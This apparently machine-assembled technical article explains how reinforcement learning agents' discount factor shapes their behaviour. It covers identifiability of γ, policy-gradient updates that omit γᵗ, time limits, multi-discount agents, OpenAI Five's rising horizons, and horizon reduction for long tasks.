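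Setting γ as close to 1 as the computer allows can also fail. Schneckenreither gives an example with two loops of two steps each, where one gives a reward of 2 and then 0, and the other gives 0 and then 2. Both average 1 per step, but every discount factor below 1 gives the first loop a higher value. At γ = 1 − 10⁻⁹, each loop has a value of about a billion and the two values differ by about 1, which is too small a difference for 32-bit arithmetic to represent at that size. Dewanto and Gallagher therefore recommend a γ above the threshold but not too close to 1.

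### What a choice reveals about γ

An observer who knows the rewards can infer from a choice which discount factors would explain it. If an optimal agent goes left in the two-choice task, its γ is below 0.84. But the discount factors that explain a choice don't always form a single range.

In a task that Samiei and colleagues call the hazard fork, the agent can take a reward of 10 immediately or follow a path that gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The path is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the agent is too impatient to wait for the 50, and above it, the agent gives the later loss enough weight to avoid the path. An agent that takes the 10 could therefore be either very impatient or quite patient.

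The best action can change back and forth any number of times. For any list of discount factors, Grand-Clément and Petrik show how to build a task with two actions where the best action changes at each value on the list and nowhere else. With changes at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, this takes six states. (The theorem of Jiang and colleagues that higher discount factors allow more policies doesn't conflict with this, since it counts the policies that are optimal in at least one possible world, not those that are optimal in a particular one.)

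Leaving out later losses makes the choice easier to interpret. In the trap-jackpot fork, another task from Samiei and colleagues, the agent chooses between 10 at once and a later jackpot with a discounted value of 200γ⁴. The best choice changes only once, at a γ of about 0.47. This is the same comparison as in the two-choice task, except that waiting multiplies the reward by 20 instead of 2. The agent's choice still gives only an upper or lower limit on γ, and narrowing it down takes several choices with different rewards.

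### When the observer doesn't know the rewards

Inferring γ is much harder without knowing what the agent finds rewarding. An agent that goes left in the two-choice task may be impatient, or it may be perfectly patient and value the left-hand outcome more. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that any such method needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how an agent's preferences lead to its actions. The discount factor is usually part of that assumption. Even if the model is correct, different rewards can produce the same optimal policy.

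If the observer knows neither the rewards nor the discount, behaviour in a single task can't identify γ. For the bus manager with γ = 0.9, replacing the engine in the high-mileage state has a long-run value of 4.31, and keeping it has a long-run value of 4.08. A myopic manager with γ = 0 will always act the same way if its immediate reward for each action, in both the high-mileage and low-mileage states, equals the first manager's long-run value for that action. The same method works for any optimal policy and any pair of discount factors, because we can always adjust the immediate rewards to make up for a change in how much the future counts.

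The myopic manager's rewards are contrived, but an observer may not be able to rule them out by assuming that simpler explanations are better. Skalse and Abate cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann about algorithms that learn the reward and the behavioural model together from one stream of behaviour. If such an algorithm selects explanations that are simple overall, it can always end up with a degenerate answer that gets the agent's preferences wrong.

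With a trained agent, we at least know which reward the designers used. This helps a great deal if the agent values only that reward. But we would be asking the same kind of question about the agent's goal as about its discount factor, namely whether the agent acquired the one used in training. An observer would have to assume an answer for one to test the other.

Knowing an agent's discount isn't enough to determine its rewards, either. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove this for agents that choose better actions more often but not always, so that an observer can see how strongly they prefer one action to another. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.5 chooses equally often between a reward of 1 now and some other path. That path might pay 1 now, or nothing now and 2 on the next step. Both are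 worth 1 to this agent, so an observer can't tell from its choices which is correct. But an agent with γ = 0.9 would value the delayed 2 at 1.8 and usually take that path, so an observer who picked the wrong explanation would mispredict what this more patient agent would do with the same rewards. Skalse and Abate show that this problem arises in nearly every task of limited length, whenever the two agents discount the first step of delay differently.

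Combining observations of an agent from several environments can reduce the ambiguity about its rewards, a result Skalse and Abate credit to Cao and colleagues. In the bus example, it could also help identify the discount. If the supplier began delivering worn-out engines, and both managers knew it, the manager with γ = 0.9 would stop buying them. The myopic manager would keep buying them because each replacement would still bring a reward of 4.31.

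### A test for patience and foresight

A good test would have the agent choose between sooner and later rewards in a setting where it knows what each choice leads to. Both options should take the same total time and end in the same state, so that taking the sooner reward doesn't let the agent start the next round early. Neither option should include other rewards or losses along the way.

The test should begin with both rewards at the same delay. If one branch gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 2, both after 20 steps, an agent that foresees both outcomes will take the 2 at any γ above 0. An agent that chooses at random here hasn't connected its choice with the rewards, so offering it a sooner alternative would reveal little about its patience.

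If the agent passes, the experimenter can make the smaller reward immediate and increase the later one until the choice flips. An optimal agent with discount factor γ should accept a delay of k steps when the later reward is at least 1/γᵏ times as large. Repeating this at several delays would show whether any single γ fits. Skalse and Abate's definition of discounting also covers other patterns, including "bounded planning", in which rewards count in full up to some number of steps and not at all after that. The table shows how many times as large as the immediate reward the later one must be under different assumptions about the agent.

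| Agent | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully patient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 8.2 | 68 |
| Hyperbolic, weight 1/(1 + 0.1t) | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Bounded planning, limit of 15 steps | 1 | 1 | no reward is enough | no reward is enough |

At a delay of 40 steps, the exponential agent and the bounded planner would both turn down a reward ten times as large. If it were 100 times as large, only the exponential agent would accept it. The bounded planner would also fail the opening test at 20 steps, because both rewards lie beyond its limit.

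The experimenter should also postpone both rewards by the same amount, for example by comparing delays of 0 and 5 steps with delays of 20 and 25, since a reversal in the agent's preference would rule out any constant γ. Skalse and Abate illustrate such a reversal with an agent deciding whether to join a gym. Joining gives a reward of −1, exercising on the next step gives −16, and the benefit on the step after that is 30. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the agent wants to join and exercise. Once it has joined, the weights start again from the present, so exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1 and the agent no longer wants to do it.

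The agent's discounting doesn't determine how it handles this conflict. If it sticks to its original plan, it joins and exercises. If it doesn't foresee its change of mind, it joins and then goes home. If it foresees the change, it never joins. Only exponential discounting rules out all such conflicts.

It is difficult to make sure a neural network agent knows the outcomes without also teaching it which one to choose. If designers trained the agent on the test choices using γ = 0.9, its choices would show only that the training had worked on those choices. They could instead teach it signs for the sizes and delays of rewards, then test it on combinations it had not seen in training. If its choices on the new combinations still followed a pattern in the table, that would be better evidence that the agent had a time preference of its own.

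### When no policy is best from every state

Perfect training also requires that the agent can represent the optimal policy. A table with a separate entry for each state can always do this, but a neural network may not have the capacity. Naik and colleagues argue that it may be unclear which policy such a network should learn in a task that never ends.

Suppose a network has to give the same output in states A and B. Going left gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, while going right gives 0 in A and 1 in B. If nothing else differs, always going left has the higher value in A and always going right has the higher value in B. An optimal policy is usually defined as one that has the highest value in every state, and this network can't represent such a policy.

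In a task with episodes, designers can compare policies by the total reward of an episode. In a task without end, they have to decide how much each state counts. Naik and colleagues object to counting only the starting states, since the agent may never return to them. If designers instead weight the states by how often the agent visits them, γ no longer affects which policy is best. So in a task without end, even the best possible result of training depends on how designers weight the states, which γ doesn't determine.

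## What do common training algorithms actually optimise?

Even with unlimited data, training reliably finds the policy with the highest discounted return only if its updates push towards that policy. Policy gradient methods, a popular family of algorithms that includes PPO, usually depart from the textbook update formula in how they handle the discount factor.

### The factor that implementations leave out

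A policy gradient method changes the policy's parameters, written θ, in small steps. Each step goes in the direction that raises the agent's score fastest, which is the gradient of the score. For the discounted return from the start of an episode, the gradient is

∇J = E[ Σ γᵗ · ψ(Sₜ, Aₜ) · Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ]

Here Sₜ and Aₜ are the state and action at step t, and the sum runs over the steps of the episode. Q is the discounted reward the agent can expect from that step onwards, and ψ is the change in the parameters that makes the action more likely. So each action is reinforced in proportion to the discounted reward that tends to follow it.

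The discount enters this formula twice. Inside Q, a reward that comes k steps after the action has weight γᵏ. The outer factor γᵗ scales down the whole update for an action at step t, because all of that action's consequences come at least t steps after the start of the episode. At γ = 0.99, an action at step 500 gets 0.7% of the weight it would get at step 0.

Most implementations keep the discount inside Q and drop γᵗ. With the factor in place, a robot would learn very little about how to walk after the first few hundred steps, which is rarely what its designers want. (At γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, the factor is always 1 and the issue disappears.)

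Dropping γᵗ changes how much each step of the episode counts in training, but it doesn't make the agent more patient in any particular choice. At step 500, as at step 0, the update favours the action with the higher discounted return from that step onward.

*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2020; revised October 2026) reviewed all eight policy gradient algorithms in the popular code library stable-baselines. All eight omit the factor γᵗ, but only one of the eight original papers points this out. Two of the papers wrongly present an update without γᵗ as the gradient of the discounted return. The algorithms also differ in other ways, such as whether they learn from stored old data, so a result about the update alone may not apply to all of them.

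### An update with no objective behind it

If the common update isn't the gradient of the discounted return, it might still be the gradient of something else. Nota and Thomas prove that in general it isn't, using a task with two decisions. In state 1, the agent can continue to state 2 or end the episode. In state 2, it can take a reward of 1 or nothing, and the episode ends either way. One parameter, θ₁, sets the probability p₁ of continuing, and another, θ₂, sets the probability p₂ of taking the reward. The discounted return is γp₁p₂, and the common update changes the two parameters in proportion to

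F₁ = γp₂ · p₁(1−p₁)

F₂ = p₁ · p₂(1−p₂)

The true gradient would have a γ in both lines. The second line lacks it because the second decision comes at step 1, where the dropped factor equals γ.

If F₁ and F₂ were the slopes of some score, the rate at which F₁ changes with θ₂ would have to equal the rate at which F₂ changes with θ₁. The first rate is γ times the second, so they differ whenever γ is below 1. The same problem appears when we use these slopes to add up the change in the score from p₁ = p₂ = 0.1 to p₁ = p₂ = 0.9. At γ = 0.5, the total is 0.76 if p₁ is raised first and 0.44 if p₂ is raised first. The change in a score between two points can't depend on the route taken, so there is no such score.

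This does no harm in this task. F₁ and F₂ are always positive, so both probabilities rise towards 1, and having both at 1 is the best policy at every γ above 0. Nota and Thomas note that bootstrapped value learning doesn't generally follow a gradient either, but it still converges to a reasonable answer in simple settings. They therefore ask separately whether the common update leads to a reasonable policy.

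### How the update can find the worst policy

Their second example has only one parameter, so the agent must choose action a with the same probability p in every state. It makes two decisions that matter:

| | Action a | Action b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First decision, immediate reward | +1 | −1 |
| Second decision, immediate reward | −2 | +2 |
| Second decision, reward one step later | +100 | −100 |

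When γ = 0, the discounted return is just the first reward, which averages p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The undiscounted return is the sum of all three rewards and averages 99 times as much, or 198p − 99. Both are highest when the agent always chooses a.

At γ = 0, the update weights each decision by its immediate reward. The first decision contributes 2p(1−p), which pushes p up, and the second contributes −4p(1−p), which pushes it down. The total is −2p(1−p), so p falls towards 0 from any starting point. The two returns fall to −1 and −99, their lowest possible values.

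Following either correct gradient would have raised p. The discounted gradient is 2p(1−p), which excludes the second decision because γᵗ is 0 there. The undiscounted gradient is 198p(1−p), which includes the reward of 100. The common update gives the second decision full weight but leaves out that reward, which is the decision's main consequence.

This differs from ordinary short-sightedness, in which an agent takes 1 now instead of 2 later and gets a good discounted return. In this task, always choosing a has a discounted return of 1 − 2γ + 100γ², which is positive for every γ. Always choosing b has the negative of that return, so it is worse for every γ. An observer who tried to infer the agent's γ from its final behaviour would find no value that fits.

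The example depends on the shared parameter. If the agent had a separate probability for each decision, the update would teach it to choose *a* at the first and *b* at the second, as a myopic agent with γ = 0 should. But neural networks routinely share parameters across states, so Nota and Thomas don't consider the restriction contrived.

Setting γ = 0 is also extreme. At other values the update equals (200γ − 2)p(1−p), so any γ above 0.01 would push p in the right direction. But Nota and Thomas point out that longer tasks can cause the same failure at γ = 0.99. For example, suppose the second decision comes 100 steps after the first, and the reward of ±100 comes 500 steps after that. The update again drives p to 0, although p = 1 gives the higher return with or without the discount.

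### How much the missing factor matters

Omitting γᵗ makes no difference to the final result when the policy has separate parameters for every state. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that the common update then reaches the highest possible discounted return, assuming exact updates and that an episode can begin in any state. The factor γᵗ changes how much weight the update gives to each state, but changing the policy in one state doesn't alter it in the others, so the weights affect only the speed of learning. Such an agent therefore ends up choosing as its training discount factor implies.

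*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) compares the common update with the gradient of the undiscounted return for policies with shared parameters, and proves that the two differ by at most a constant times 1−γ. In the one-parameter example, the difference is exactly 200(1−γ)p(1−p), so at γ = 0.99 the update is 196p(1−p) and the undiscounted gradient is 198p(1−p). The paper also shows that if designers raise γ towards 1 as they lower the learning rate, training has the usual guarantees of gradient ascent on undiscounted return.

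However, the constant in this bound can be large. In the long version of the example, the difference at γ = 0.99 is about 199p(1−p), slightly more than the gradient, which is why the update goes the wrong way. A γ of 0.99 is close enough to 1 to keep the difference small when the important consequences come within a few steps, but not when they take 500.

Wang and colleagues prove a similar bound for the discounted gradient, scaled so that the state weights add up to 1. They also trained small networks on two grid worlds and a task where the agent swings up a jointed arm. Agents trained with and without γᵗ generally became more alike as γ approached 1. At lower values of γ, leaving out γᵗ could speed up learning, though in some settings the agents trained with it improved faster at first.

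Zhang and colleagues compared standard PPO, which omits γᵗ, with a version that restores it. They tested both on simulated robots, in 12 combinations of robot and discount factor, and scored them on discounted return. Standard PPO did better in 8 of the 12, even though the version with γᵗ uses the correct formula for optimising discounted return.

They suspected that late steps help the network learn useful features, even when they hardly count towards the score. To test this, they gave the network two policy outputs on top of shared layers. One controlled the robot and was trained with the γᵗ weights. The other was trained with the remaining weight, 1−γᵗ, and never controlled the robot, so late steps could affect the robot's behaviour almost only through the shared layers. This network did better than the restored version in all eight cases and roughly matched standard PPO in five.

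Zhang and colleagues then reversed the sign of the reward late in each episode, once γᵗ had fallen below 0.05 (step 59 at γ = 0.95). What the robot does after that hardly affects its discounted return, but the behaviour that earned reward before now loses it. Standard PPO did much worse than the restored version in 10 of the 12 combinations, because its updates gave late steps as much influence over the policy as early ones. That works well when late steps resemble early ones, but it doesn't maximise discounted return from the start of an episode.

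### When γ drops out of the ranking

In a task that never ends, γ does not affect which policy is best if designers average each policy's discounted value over the states it visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Naik and colleagues show why with a short calculation.

Let d(s) be the fraction of time that a policy spends in state s in the long run, and let r̄ be its average reward per step. Suppose the agent starts in a random state, chosen with probabilities d(s). Since these are long-run fractions, the probabilities are the same one step later, and at every step after that. The expected reward is therefore r̄ at every step, and the average discounted value is

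Σ d(s)v(s) = r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄ / (1−γ)

Changing γ multiplies every policy's result by the same number, so the policy with the highest average reward ranks first at any γ. The same argument works for other patterns of discounting whose weights add up to a finite number, which excludes hyperbolic discounting.

We can check this with the bus engines from the first section. A manager who replaces worn engines has a low-mileage engine two thirds of the time and earns 0.5 per period on average. A manager who never replaces them ends up with a permanently worn engine and earns 0.2 per period. Their average discounted values are 1.0 and 0.4 at γ = 0.5, and 5 and 2 at γ = 0.9, so replacing is worth 2.5 times as much in both cases.

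But a manager who acts optimally for γ = 0.5 keeps the worn engine. Keeping it for ever is worth 0.4. Replacing it costs 0.5 now and brings an engine worth 1.4 one period later, which is 0.7 after discounting, so replacing is worth only 0.2. Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state and picks the action with the highest value, would also learn to keep the worn engine.

The two methods disagree because Q-learning compares both actions from the same starting point, a worn engine. The average gives the manager who replaces engines credit for spending most periods with a better engine than the other manager has. Q-learning does not compare these averages, so γ still determines which action it chooses, as in the two-choice task.

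The common policy gradient update gives more weight to states the agent visits more often, as the average does, but like Q-learning it ignores how a change in the policy would alter those visits. Nota's bound comes from this omission. He rewrites the undiscounted return of an episode as a weighted sum of discounted values, in which the starting state has weight 1 and every later visit has weight 1−γ. A change in the policy can raise this sum by raising the values or by shifting the visits towards better states. The common update includes only the change in values, and the part it omits is proportional to 1−γ.

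According to Nota and Thomas, the paper that introduced the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm overlooked this when it stated that discounted policy gradients typically optimise average reward. The analysis it cited supports the claim only under a condition that Zhang and colleagues describe: the states the agent visits must not depend on its policy, which is unrealistic in most tasks. Naik and colleagues accept that an algorithm could estimate discounted values and correctly maximise their average over the states it visits. In such an algorithm, γ would be a tuning setting that does not affect the goal.

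### What happens at a time limit

Most training episodes stop after a fixed number of steps, and the algorithm needs a rule for valuing the last state. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two rules. The algorithm can treat the timeout as a real ending, with no further reward, or it can bootstrap past the limit by adding γ times its value estimate for the last state, as if the episode had continued.

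Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 300 steps. If the algorithm bootstraps past the limit, the correct value is 100 throughout. If it treats the timeout as an ending, the value is 95 at the start, 63 with 100 steps left and 1 on the last step. If the agent's input doesn't include the remaining time, it is trained on all these targets for the same input and learns a value in between. Pardo and colleagues found this in a pole-balancing task, where standard PPO learned a roughly constant value. When they added the remaining time to the input, it learned the decline accurately.

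An agent that knows the remaining time can also exploit the ending. In one of their toy problems, the agent can jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of −1 on every later step. The best policy is to wait until the last moment and then jump. They saw similar behaviour in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. With a limit of 300 steps and the remaining time as an input, the robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end, and would have fallen over had the episode continued. This agent ignores what would happen after the time limit, and a higher γ would not change that, because the training signal contains no reward after the limit.

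Raising γ to 1 made the training targets much less consistent for agents without a time input, and their training often failed. In Hopper, the standard agent learned to stay in place and collect the small bonus for not falling.

When the algorithm bootstraps past the time limit, only real endings, such as a fall, count as the end of reward. Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper this way in episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, but in tests of 1,000 steps the agent reached far more targets than one trained to treat timeouts as endings.

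Bootstrapping can do this because value estimates carry information from one episode to another. If the agent learns in one episode that a state is close to a reward, the update for another episode that times out in that state can use the state's estimated value. The agent can then learn about rewards further away than any single episode would reach. The estimates have to be reliable, though, so Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from varied states when the limit is short.

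The planning horizon therefore depends on whether the algorithm bootstraps past the limit, as well as on γ. The discount alone determines how much weight later rewards get only if the algorithm does so.

### Agents that learn several discounts

Some agents learn values for many discount factors at once. Fedus and colleagues built one for Atari games, using a single network with shared early layers and a separate set of outputs for each γ. The designers can then have the agent act on one set of values or on a weighted sum of them.

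A weighted sum can produce kinds of discounting that no single γ allows. The average of γᵏᵗ over all γ between 0 and 1 is 1/(1 + kt), so a suitable mix of ordinary values approximates hyperbolic discounting. Even an equal mix of two values, with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, gives a similar pattern. A reward loses about 25% of its weight over the first step of delay but only about 1% between the tenth and the eleventh. An agent that acted on this mix would be impatient about delays to an immediate reward but quite patient about further delays to a distant one.

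Fedus and colleagues tested the hyperbolic version on 19 Atari games, and it beat a strong agent with a single discount on 14 of them. They then trained a version that also learned many discounts but acted on only one. It did nearly as well, with no significant difference between the two. The improvement seems to have come from learning about many horizons, which gave the network better internal features, rather than from weighing delayed rewards differently. They had expected hyperbolic discounting to help only when an agent faces an unknown risk and real choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, and Atari games may offer little of either.

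The weights in that agent are fixed, but Samiei and colleagues built one that learns them. Their agent keeps ten separate tables of values, with discount factors from 0.5 to 1, and a small network sets the weight of each table according to the current state. The agent acts on the weighted sum of the tables, and training adjusts the weights to make this sum predict undiscounted reward.

The agent trained on three grid tasks in a row, switching after every 4,000 episodes. In the first task, it had to collect 40 scattered items, and agents with a single discount did best with discount horizons of 16 or 32 steps. In the second, it had to reach a distant goal while avoiding lava, and horizons of 32 to 512 steps worked best. In the third, a jackpot disappeared after a time limit and smaller rewards were scattered around four rooms, and a horizon of 128 steps worked best.

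The learned weights mostly followed these differences. In the first task, the agent relied on the lower discount factors, and in the second, all but two of the ten runs shifted towards the range that worked well when used alone. In the third, however, only four runs settled on a discount factor between 0.969 and 0.992, the range that suited the task, and the agent collected the small rewards inconsistently. But it reached the jackpot in every run, including runs that favoured a discount factor with which a single-discount agent failed to reach it, so the mix evidently did more than select one good γ. Because its weights depend on the state, such an agent can also discount steeply in one part of the grid and hardly at all in another, so no single training discount factor could describe how it discounts.

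## What happens to behaviour when only the discount factor is changed?

A higher γ gives an agent more reason to work for distant rewards, but it also makes learning noisier, which can leave the agent worse at obtaining them. An agent's score combines both effects, so when we compare agents trained on the same task with different values of γ, we also have to look at what they do.

### Fifteen cities and a deadline

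*Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2022) introduces three tasks for a simulated robot in which the value of an early move depends on its consequences much later. In PointTSP, the robot has up to 2,000 steps to visit 15 "cities" in a flat area. It gets a reward of 1 for each new city, plus 0.01 for every step left over if it reaches them all. TimedTSP gives each city a deadline, and the episode ends as soon as the robot misses one. In ColourMatch, driving into any of six zones changes that zone's colour, and the robot has to make all six match. Every episode has a new random layout, so the robot can't memorise a route.

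PPO agents were trained at γ = 0.99, 0.9975 and 1, and scored on undiscounted reward. The two lower values have discount horizons of 100 and 400 steps. Although training at γ = 1 optimises exactly what is scored, lower discount factors did better on all three tasks, most clearly on TimedTSP. From these scores alone, we might conclude that patience is of little use in these tasks.

PPO struggled at γ = 1 because the undiscounted returns were noisy, which made them hard for the critic to learn. Li and colleagues changed the critic to predict the spread of the return as well as its average, so that it makes smaller updates where the outcome is very uncertain. With this change, agents trained at γ = 1 did about as well as ordinary PPO at γ = 0.99 on two tasks and better on TimedTSP. The change brought no benefit at γ = 0.99, so the new critic alone can't explain the improvement.

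The agents also behaved differently. In one difficult TimedTSP layout, two cities were close to their deadlines from the start. Agents trained at γ = 1 went straight to those two in every recorded run. Agents trained at γ = 0.99 always drove to the nearest city first and soon missed a deadline in most runs.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that by missing the deadline, the robot loses ten cities it would otherwise have reached at 100-step intervals from step 300 onwards. Without a discount, it loses 10 points. At γ = 0.99, those ten cities are worth only 0.08 points at the start, while reaching the first city after 50 steps instead of 100 adds 0.24.

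Li and colleagues then scored the same agents both ways. The table includes a third agent with two networks, one trained without a discount to pick the next city and one trained at γ = 0.99 to drive there.

| Agent | PointTSP, scored at γ = 0.99 | PointTSP, undiscounted | TimedTSP, scored at γ = 0.99 | TimedTSP, undiscounted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, γ = 0.99 | 1.13 | 23.48 | 1.12 | 14.15 |
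| Modified PPO, γ = 1 | 0.66 | 23.36 | 0.67 | 16.19 |
| City-picking agent | 0.81 | 24.24 | 0.91 | 21.95 |

On TimedTSP, the agent trained at 0.99 has the best discounted score and the worst undiscounted one. It does better than the others at what its training discount factor rewards, so it isn't simply a worse agent, and this is good evidence that the discount shaped its choices. On PointTSP, it reached the first few cities sooner than the city-picking agent, but it often left outlying cities until last and took longer to visit all 15.

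In ColourMatch, by contrast, the city-picking design, choosing among coloured zones, beat ordinary PPO under both ways of scoring. The discount alone can't explain why an agent does badly at the discounted objective it trained on, so PPO must also have failed to learn which moves were good.

### When episodes differ in length

Some tasks have episodes of very different lengths, so one γ may cover all of a short episode but only a small part of a long one. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, studied an agent that adjusts a genetic algorithm while it runs. The algorithm searches for a hidden string of bits. It makes altered copies of its current guess, scores each copy by how many bits are correct, and keeps the best. The agent chooses how many copies to make at each step.

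Theorists had already found a very good policy for this choice, so researchers can compare the agent with it. Under that policy, if f of the n bits are right, the program makes about √(n/(n−f)) copies. For a string of 1,000 bits, that means one copy when half the bits are right and about 32 when only one is still wrong.

A conventional discount factor consistently lowered performance when episode lengths differed a lot. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to how much of the episode the discount horizon covers. At γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, which is all of a 100-step episode but only a tenth of a 1,000-step one. Setting γ = 1 solved the problem for DDQN, a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks.

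For PPO, though, γ = 1 led to severe problems with noise. Automated tuning of its other settings made training steadier, but PPO still didn't find an effective policy. Nguyen and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to insufficient exploration, so PPO's failure is weak evidence about patience. DDQN may have done better because it bootstraps from the next state, an approach that also helped at γ = 1 in some of Zhang and colleagues' robot tasks.

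### OpenAI Five

The largest experiment of this kind comes from OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 and beat the world champions in April 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy the other's base, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acted 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times a game, and trained with PPO by playing against itself. Its reward included points for winning and for things like gathering resources.

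OpenAI Five trained for ten months, and its designers kept raising the discount factor, γ, during that time. OpenAI (2018) described an early increase from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life of future rewards from 46 seconds to five minutes. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives a value of about 0.999841. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the same changes as discount horizons, which rose from 60 to 840 seconds over the whole run. Even the 60-second horizon corresponds to a discount factor well above the usual 0.99.

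| Discount horizon | γ | Weight, at the start, of a reward 45 minutes later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 seconds | 0.9978 | about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 180 seconds | 0.9993 | about 0.0000003 |
| 360 seconds | 0.9996 | about 0.0006 |
| 840 seconds | 0.9998 | about 0.04 |

Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued training it with several different horizons, including 180 seconds as a control. They started with a skilled agent because they didn't expect a beginner to plan far ahead. Versions trained with longer horizons beat the original agent more often, up to the longest horizon tried (6 to 12 minutes), although the gains became smaller.

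Berner and colleagues conclude that training can produce actions that maximise rewards 6 to 12 minutes ahead. The win rates don't quite establish this, because a longer horizon also gives more weight to rewards at shorter delays. A reward four minutes away has a weight of 0.26 with a 3-minute horizon and 0.72 with a 12-minute horizon, so the agents might have improved by taking better account of consequences three or four minutes away. The experiment shows that raising γ improved an already strong agent, but measuring the agent's planning horizon would require changing consequences at known delays and seeing which changes affect its play.

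The last increase in the horizon, from 360 to 840 seconds, seems to have mattered little. Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch, raising its horizon from 180 to only 360 seconds, and it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. They therefore list the last increase among the changes that turned out not to be important. But this wasn't a controlled test of the horizon, because Rerun also trained on the final version of the game from the beginning, whereas OpenAI Five had to adapt to a series of changes.

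OpenAI Five's style of play changed over those ten months too. Early on, it went for large fights instead of building up resources, and it had no way to recover if it fell behind. Later, it avoided fights when it was behind and gathered resources. OpenAI also saw it give up gold in the short term for control of the map, and took this as evidence that it was optimising over a long horizon. We would expect these changes from a rising γ, but we can't credit it alone, because the agent's network also grew, the designers changed other training settings, and the agent had far more practice.

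Even the final agent used up items and slow-recharging abilities more readily than human players, who tend to save them in case a better opportunity comes. This could be a sign of impatience, or the humans may be too cautious.

### Why a high discount factor can leave an agent short-sighted

OpenAI Five's long horizon depended heavily on its critic. Its learning algorithm was set to give almost no direct weight to actual rewards more than about ten seconds after an action, and it used the critic's estimates for everything later. Setting γ to 0.9998 gives those estimates heavy weight but doesn't make them accurate.

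Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, show how much can go wrong. In their four main tasks, they kept γ at 0.999, a discount horizon of 1,000 steps, and varied the learning method. The agents learned from fixed recordings of a simulated robot and had to produce whatever final arrangement the experimenters specified. In one task, a robot arm has to solve a puzzle called Lights Out on a four-by-five grid of buttons.

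The table shows how often three agents solved this puzzle for different numbers of recorded steps. SAC+BC is a version of soft actor-critic that stays close to the recorded behaviour and bootstraps after every step. The second agent is the same except that its critic adds up 25 steps of recorded reward before bootstrapping. The third, SHARSA, also bootstraps after 25 steps, but it splits the policy into one part that chooses an intermediate goal and another that chooses actions to reach it.

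| Recorded steps | SAC+BC | SAC+BC with 25-step updates | SHARSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 million | 19% | 40% | 95% |
| 100 million | 19% | 71% | 96% |
| 1 billion | 16% | 71% | 96% |

A thousand times more data didn't help ordinary SAC+BC. With a billion steps, it reached one of the five test arrangements 79% of the time and never reached the other four. Park and colleagues also tried networks up to 35 times larger, longer training and many other settings, but in general none of these worked as well as shortening the horizon. With 100 million recorded steps of a humanoid robot walking through a giant maze, longer updates raised the success rate from 36% to 91%.

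One reason is that errors accumulate through bootstrapping. At γ = 0.999, the accumulated error can reach 1,000 times the error in a single update. An agent that bootstraps only every 25 steps discounts by γ²⁵ between one estimate and the next, so its accumulated error can reach only about 40 times the error in a single update, assuming the error per update is the same.

Park and colleagues checked this explanation in a much simpler task, a combination lock with 256 to 4,096 positions. Each position has one correct action, which moves the agent forward, and one wrong action, which sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until the lock opens. They compared a Q-learning agent that bootstrapped after every step with one that bootstrapped after 64 steps. Both used γ = 1 and had the same correct values to learn.

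As the locks got longer, the one-step agent's success rate fell faster than the other agent's. Its individual updates fitted their targets about as well, but its value estimates were much less accurate, and the errors grew with distance from the end of the lock. An agent with such a critic can choose well near a goal and badly far from it, so it looks short-sighted even though it was trained without discounting.

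Better value estimates might not be enough, because the policy also has to turn them into actions, which is harder for distant goals. An agent can reach the next corner of a maze knowing only which way the corner lies, but to reach the far side it has to choose its first turn based on the layout of the whole maze. A single network must learn all these combinations of position, goal and action, while splitting the policy gives each part an easier task to learn.

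Two agents that only imitated the recordings help to separate this problem from errors in the critic. With a billion recorded steps of a task that involved rearranging eight cubes, the agent with a single policy never succeeded, while the agent with a split policy succeeded 27% of the time. Bootstrapping can't explain the difference, because neither agent had a critic.

Shorter horizons aren't a complete solution. With a million recorded steps, SAC+BC did better on the puzzle than either alternative. SHARSA's success rate on the cubes fell from 36% to 21% when the data grew from 100 million to a billion steps. None of the methods mastered all four tasks. Li and colleagues found that dividing behaviour into 200-step skills did no better than ordinary PPO. Their city-picking agent did well because they chose intermediate goals that suited the task.

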